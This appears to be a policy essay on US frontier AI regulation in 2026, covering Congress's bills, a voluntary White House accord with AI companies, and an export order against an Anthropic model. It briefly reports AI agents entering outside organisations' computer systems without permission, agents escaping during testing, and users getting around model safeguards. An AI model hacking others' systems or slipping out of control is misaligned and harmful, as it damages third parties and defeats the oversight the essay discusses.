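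The ozone treaty is the best evidence that governments can act before a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Most of the skin cancers and cataracts that scientists feared were still decades away.

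The ozone hole is a debatable example of a focusing event. It was sudden, frightening and easy to show on a map, but scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs caused it, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the hole did not drive the talks. Other conditions were unusually favorable to a treaty. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which eased the fear of losing business to them. In 1990, after the evidence had improved, governments tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out.

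Frontier AI shares some of these advantages, most importantly the small number of producers, though it lacks a substitute. DuPont could sell a different chemical, but nobody has a product that does what a frontier model does without the abilities that make it dangerous.

### Warnings and bills in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They revealed the possibility of much greater harm, but they killed nobody, and the public often learned about them from the companies. On September 16, ARI (2026) and other safety and consumer groups complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents involving unreleased models. The groups asked for binding government standards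 and mandatory independent audits.

The alarm grew in September because people inside the industry joined in. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products could threaten humanity's survival. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger and said each company was responsible for its own products.

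President Trump responded on September 14, writing that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and comparing it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In another post that day, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies.

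House Speaker Mike Johnson made a more reasoned case. He said companies can "self-police" and should slow down if they want to. He argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. His case for self-policing has some merit, since the developers understand their models better than anyone else and have customers to lose. But Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down together, and a company that slows down alone falls behind the others. Johnson was also arguing against a moratorium, which is a stronger policy than the audits and emergency shutdowns in the main bills in Congress.

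Members of Congress had several proposals. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old proposal to have the Energy Department test advanced models, writing that the recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what swarms of agents could do. In the House, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a human-operated "kill switch". Their bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

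None of the proposals reached a vote before the election. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't think any solution was close to a vote. On September 15, the day after Trump's posts, Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch. Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

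Solender points out that the parties cooperate most often during crises, and that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. But President Biden supported all three. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and there were several proposals in September 2026, but the president and the House leadership were both unwilling to act.

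### The accord of September 29

Trump and Johnson instead invited the companies' leaders to lunch. The lunch led to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump signed with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, according to the accord, it "may make sense" to eventually put the companies' steps into law.

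Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company promises "robust internal controls" that, among other things, keep its models from hacking. Company staff monitor the controls, and an outside auditor assesses whether they work. A committee of the company's board then reviews the reports from both.

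Outside audits are a strong measure by the standard set earlier, but only if companies have to accept them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Several of the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to. Executives who disagreed sharply about the danger could sign the same text, which suggests that it demanded little of them.

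The accord might still become partly enforceable under California law. If a company included its promise to hire an auditor in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the state's attorney general could presumably enforce the promise. The accord does not require companies to include it.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about frontier AI open. The practical case for it is speed. On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for the "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for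 control standards and board reviews. Illinois's compulsory audits start a year later.

Still, this order means companies will choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply. The government's own testers may not be a fully independent check either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at the federal AI testing centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent.

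Other governments also made promises first. A week before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The agreement resembles the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl but has much less legal force. Trump said he hadn't wanted to do more because America was ahead. In November several governments declared in Paris that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

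### After the Democratic victory

The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, and the party argues that the rapid growth of AI demands action, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports. Democrats began to publish stronger bills almost at once.

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the act would bring "an outside set of eyes" to the companies' work and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rank it above two other serious proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. None of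 the three bills would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department tests advanced models | Introduced in 2025, no vote |
| Lieu–Moran | A "kill switch", and federal power to order shutdowns | Introduced, no vote |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | No agreed bill |
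| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with private bodies doing the checks | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability | Discussion draft |

The SAFE draft goes well beyond the measures that California dropped in 2025. Government evaluators would test a model even before its developer used it internally, which would cover agents that escape during testing. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company hacked by an agent could claim damages. The federal testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

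Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the bill became law in July 2027, which would be quick, most of it would apply from January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. If costs kept falling at the rate Ball estimates, an ability that was expensive in December 2026 would be more than a hundred times cheaper by then.

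### What weakened and what didn't

Low salience weakened more than any other obstacle. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The 91% isn't much of a change from 2025, when Gallup asked a different question and found 80% support for safety rules. But politicians now expect voters to act on such opinions. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country, though much of the campaigning was about data centres.

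The industry also became less united against regulation. In 2024, a senator who opposed regulation could say that nearly every large developer opposed it too. By the end of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly said that development should make room for safety. Hashim and colleagues note that Altman and Brockman have since called for standards to keep people in control of AI. These statements are still general, as was Altman's call for licences in 2023.

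Trump's opposition did not weaken. On the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and a Democratic Congress would need many Republican votes to override a veto. Yet his administration already reviews some models before release and has stopped two of them, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise that approach. Perhaps Trump objects less to restricting AI companies than to letting Congress decide how he does it. If so, he might sign a bill that gave the president wide discretion, but the Democrats who will control Congress have little reason to write one.

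Legislators didn't gain any time either. The incidents came to light just before a recess and an election, and in January supporters will have to reintroduce their bills and wait for new committee chairs to choose between them.

Disagreement over the remedy may have grown. In 2025 the dispute was mostly about whether to have federal rules and whether they should override state laws. Now supporters of strong rules must also choose between licences, government evaluators and private verifiers. A legislator can also take the danger seriously and still vote against every bill in the table. Roll Call quotes the Republican senator Thom Tillis, who rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress "could codify some of them".

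### Does a strong law need a disaster?

Many people conclude from cases like thalidomide that only a disaster will bring a strong AI law. The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well at the federal level, where a near miss led to a voluntary accord rather than a law. Nobody yet knows what a catastrophe would lead to.

A disaster can create near-unanimity in Congress, which a near miss usually can't. Every voting member of both chambers supported the drug bill in 1962, so no president could have stopped it with a veto. The hacks of 2026 produced nothing close to that support, so Trump's opposition still mattered. An election can also replace a president who would veto a bill, but the next presidential election is in 2028.

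But the claim is too strong as a general rule. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before most of the harm had occurred, the EU adopted its AI Act without an AI disaster, and Illinois has required audits. People also remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the ones that didn't, so disasters seem to lead to laws more often than they do. Chernobyl shows that the hardest rules can take years to adopt even after a terrible accident.

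Waiting for a disaster is also a much worse strategy for some dangers than for others. After thalidomide, regulators could still protect children born later, but if a model escaped human control, there might be nobody able to learn from the mistake.

### Does attention grow before any disaster?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is more hopeful. In his November 2023 essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he argued that many predictions of AI catastrophe rest on the mistaken assumption that society will ignore the danger until it is too late. He expected public concern and regulation to grow as AI became more capable and people saw it at work. On this view, advocates should worry less about getting any regulation and more about getting good regulation.

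Barnett was right about attention, which grew without a catastrophe. Hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem in 2025, but a year later most voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had mattered a good deal to their choice. Proposals also grew stronger, from California's transparency law in 2025 to audits in Illinois and then the SAFE draft. The Mythos model's capabilities frightened the White House in April 2026, before the summer's incidents, as one would expect from Barnett's argument.

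Barnett has so far been less right about federal law. Three years after his essay, Congress has passed no frontier safety statute. He could fairly reply that he was describing a trend and that the new Congress hasn't met yet. A harder problem for him is that if concern about AI grows steadily but its abilities grow faster, regulation could become stricter every year and still fall further behind.

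It is also hard to tell how much of the attention came from capability and how much from the incidents, because more capable agents cause more incidents and the two will usually rise together. If frontier models keep improving through 2027 with no new scare, and Congress still passes a strong law, that would be good evidence for Barnett's view. If interest collapses instead, that would mean most of the attention came from the incidents.

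### Are crisis laws badly made?

Some people fear the opposite problem, that lawmakers will act too abruptly and pass a bad law. The best recent example of abrupt action is the export directive of June 12, 2026. Much of the public account comes from Anthropic and unnamed officials, and each side had an interest in blaming the other.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its Mythos 5 model, on Tuesday, June 9. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on Thursday he was concerned that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On Friday afternoon,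 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access.

Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026) reported that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a model, so the order was in practice a recall.

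The restriction was poorly suited to the reported problem, because an American criminal can get around weak safeguards as easily as a foreign one. Officials probably used export controls because they were the compulsory power they could use most readily. Ten days earlier, Trump had set up a system for vetting models before release, but had made it voluntary.

A senior administration official defended the order by blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the reported weaknesses, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). If the danger was real, acting within days was far better than waiting for Congress. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and said the order hadn't specified the security concern. But it didn't object to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe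 releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press, 2026).

The directive wasn't a new law, so it is only indirect evidence about crisis legislation and better evidence of what a government does in a crisis when it has no suitable law. An official who wants to stop a model will look for whatever power exists, and the resulting restriction may be too broad, aimed at the wrong people and hard for the company to challenge. This should worry people who oppose early regulation because they fear clumsy restrictions, since the lack of a suitable law didn't prevent such a restriction.

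Laws that Congress passes after a crisis vary a good deal. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half with little benefit to patients. His critics answered that the decline had begun before the law and also happened in other countries. The law's requirement to prove that a drug works has lasted more than sixty years, and few people now want to abolish it.

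Having a draft ready does not guarantee a good law. The legal scholar Roberta Romano made this point in 2005 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She argued that advocates had put forward existing proposals they favoured, and that legislators in a hurry had not checked the research, which gave little reason to think some of the reforms would work.

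The quality of a crisis law therefore depends a good deal on how much criticism its draft received before the crisis. Kefauver's bill had been through more than two years of hearings and hostile amendments. The SAFE draft is days old, but Beyer has asked experts for comments and is working with the relevant committees, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. If another scare comes in the spring, Congress will at least have a draft that opponents have had time to criticize.
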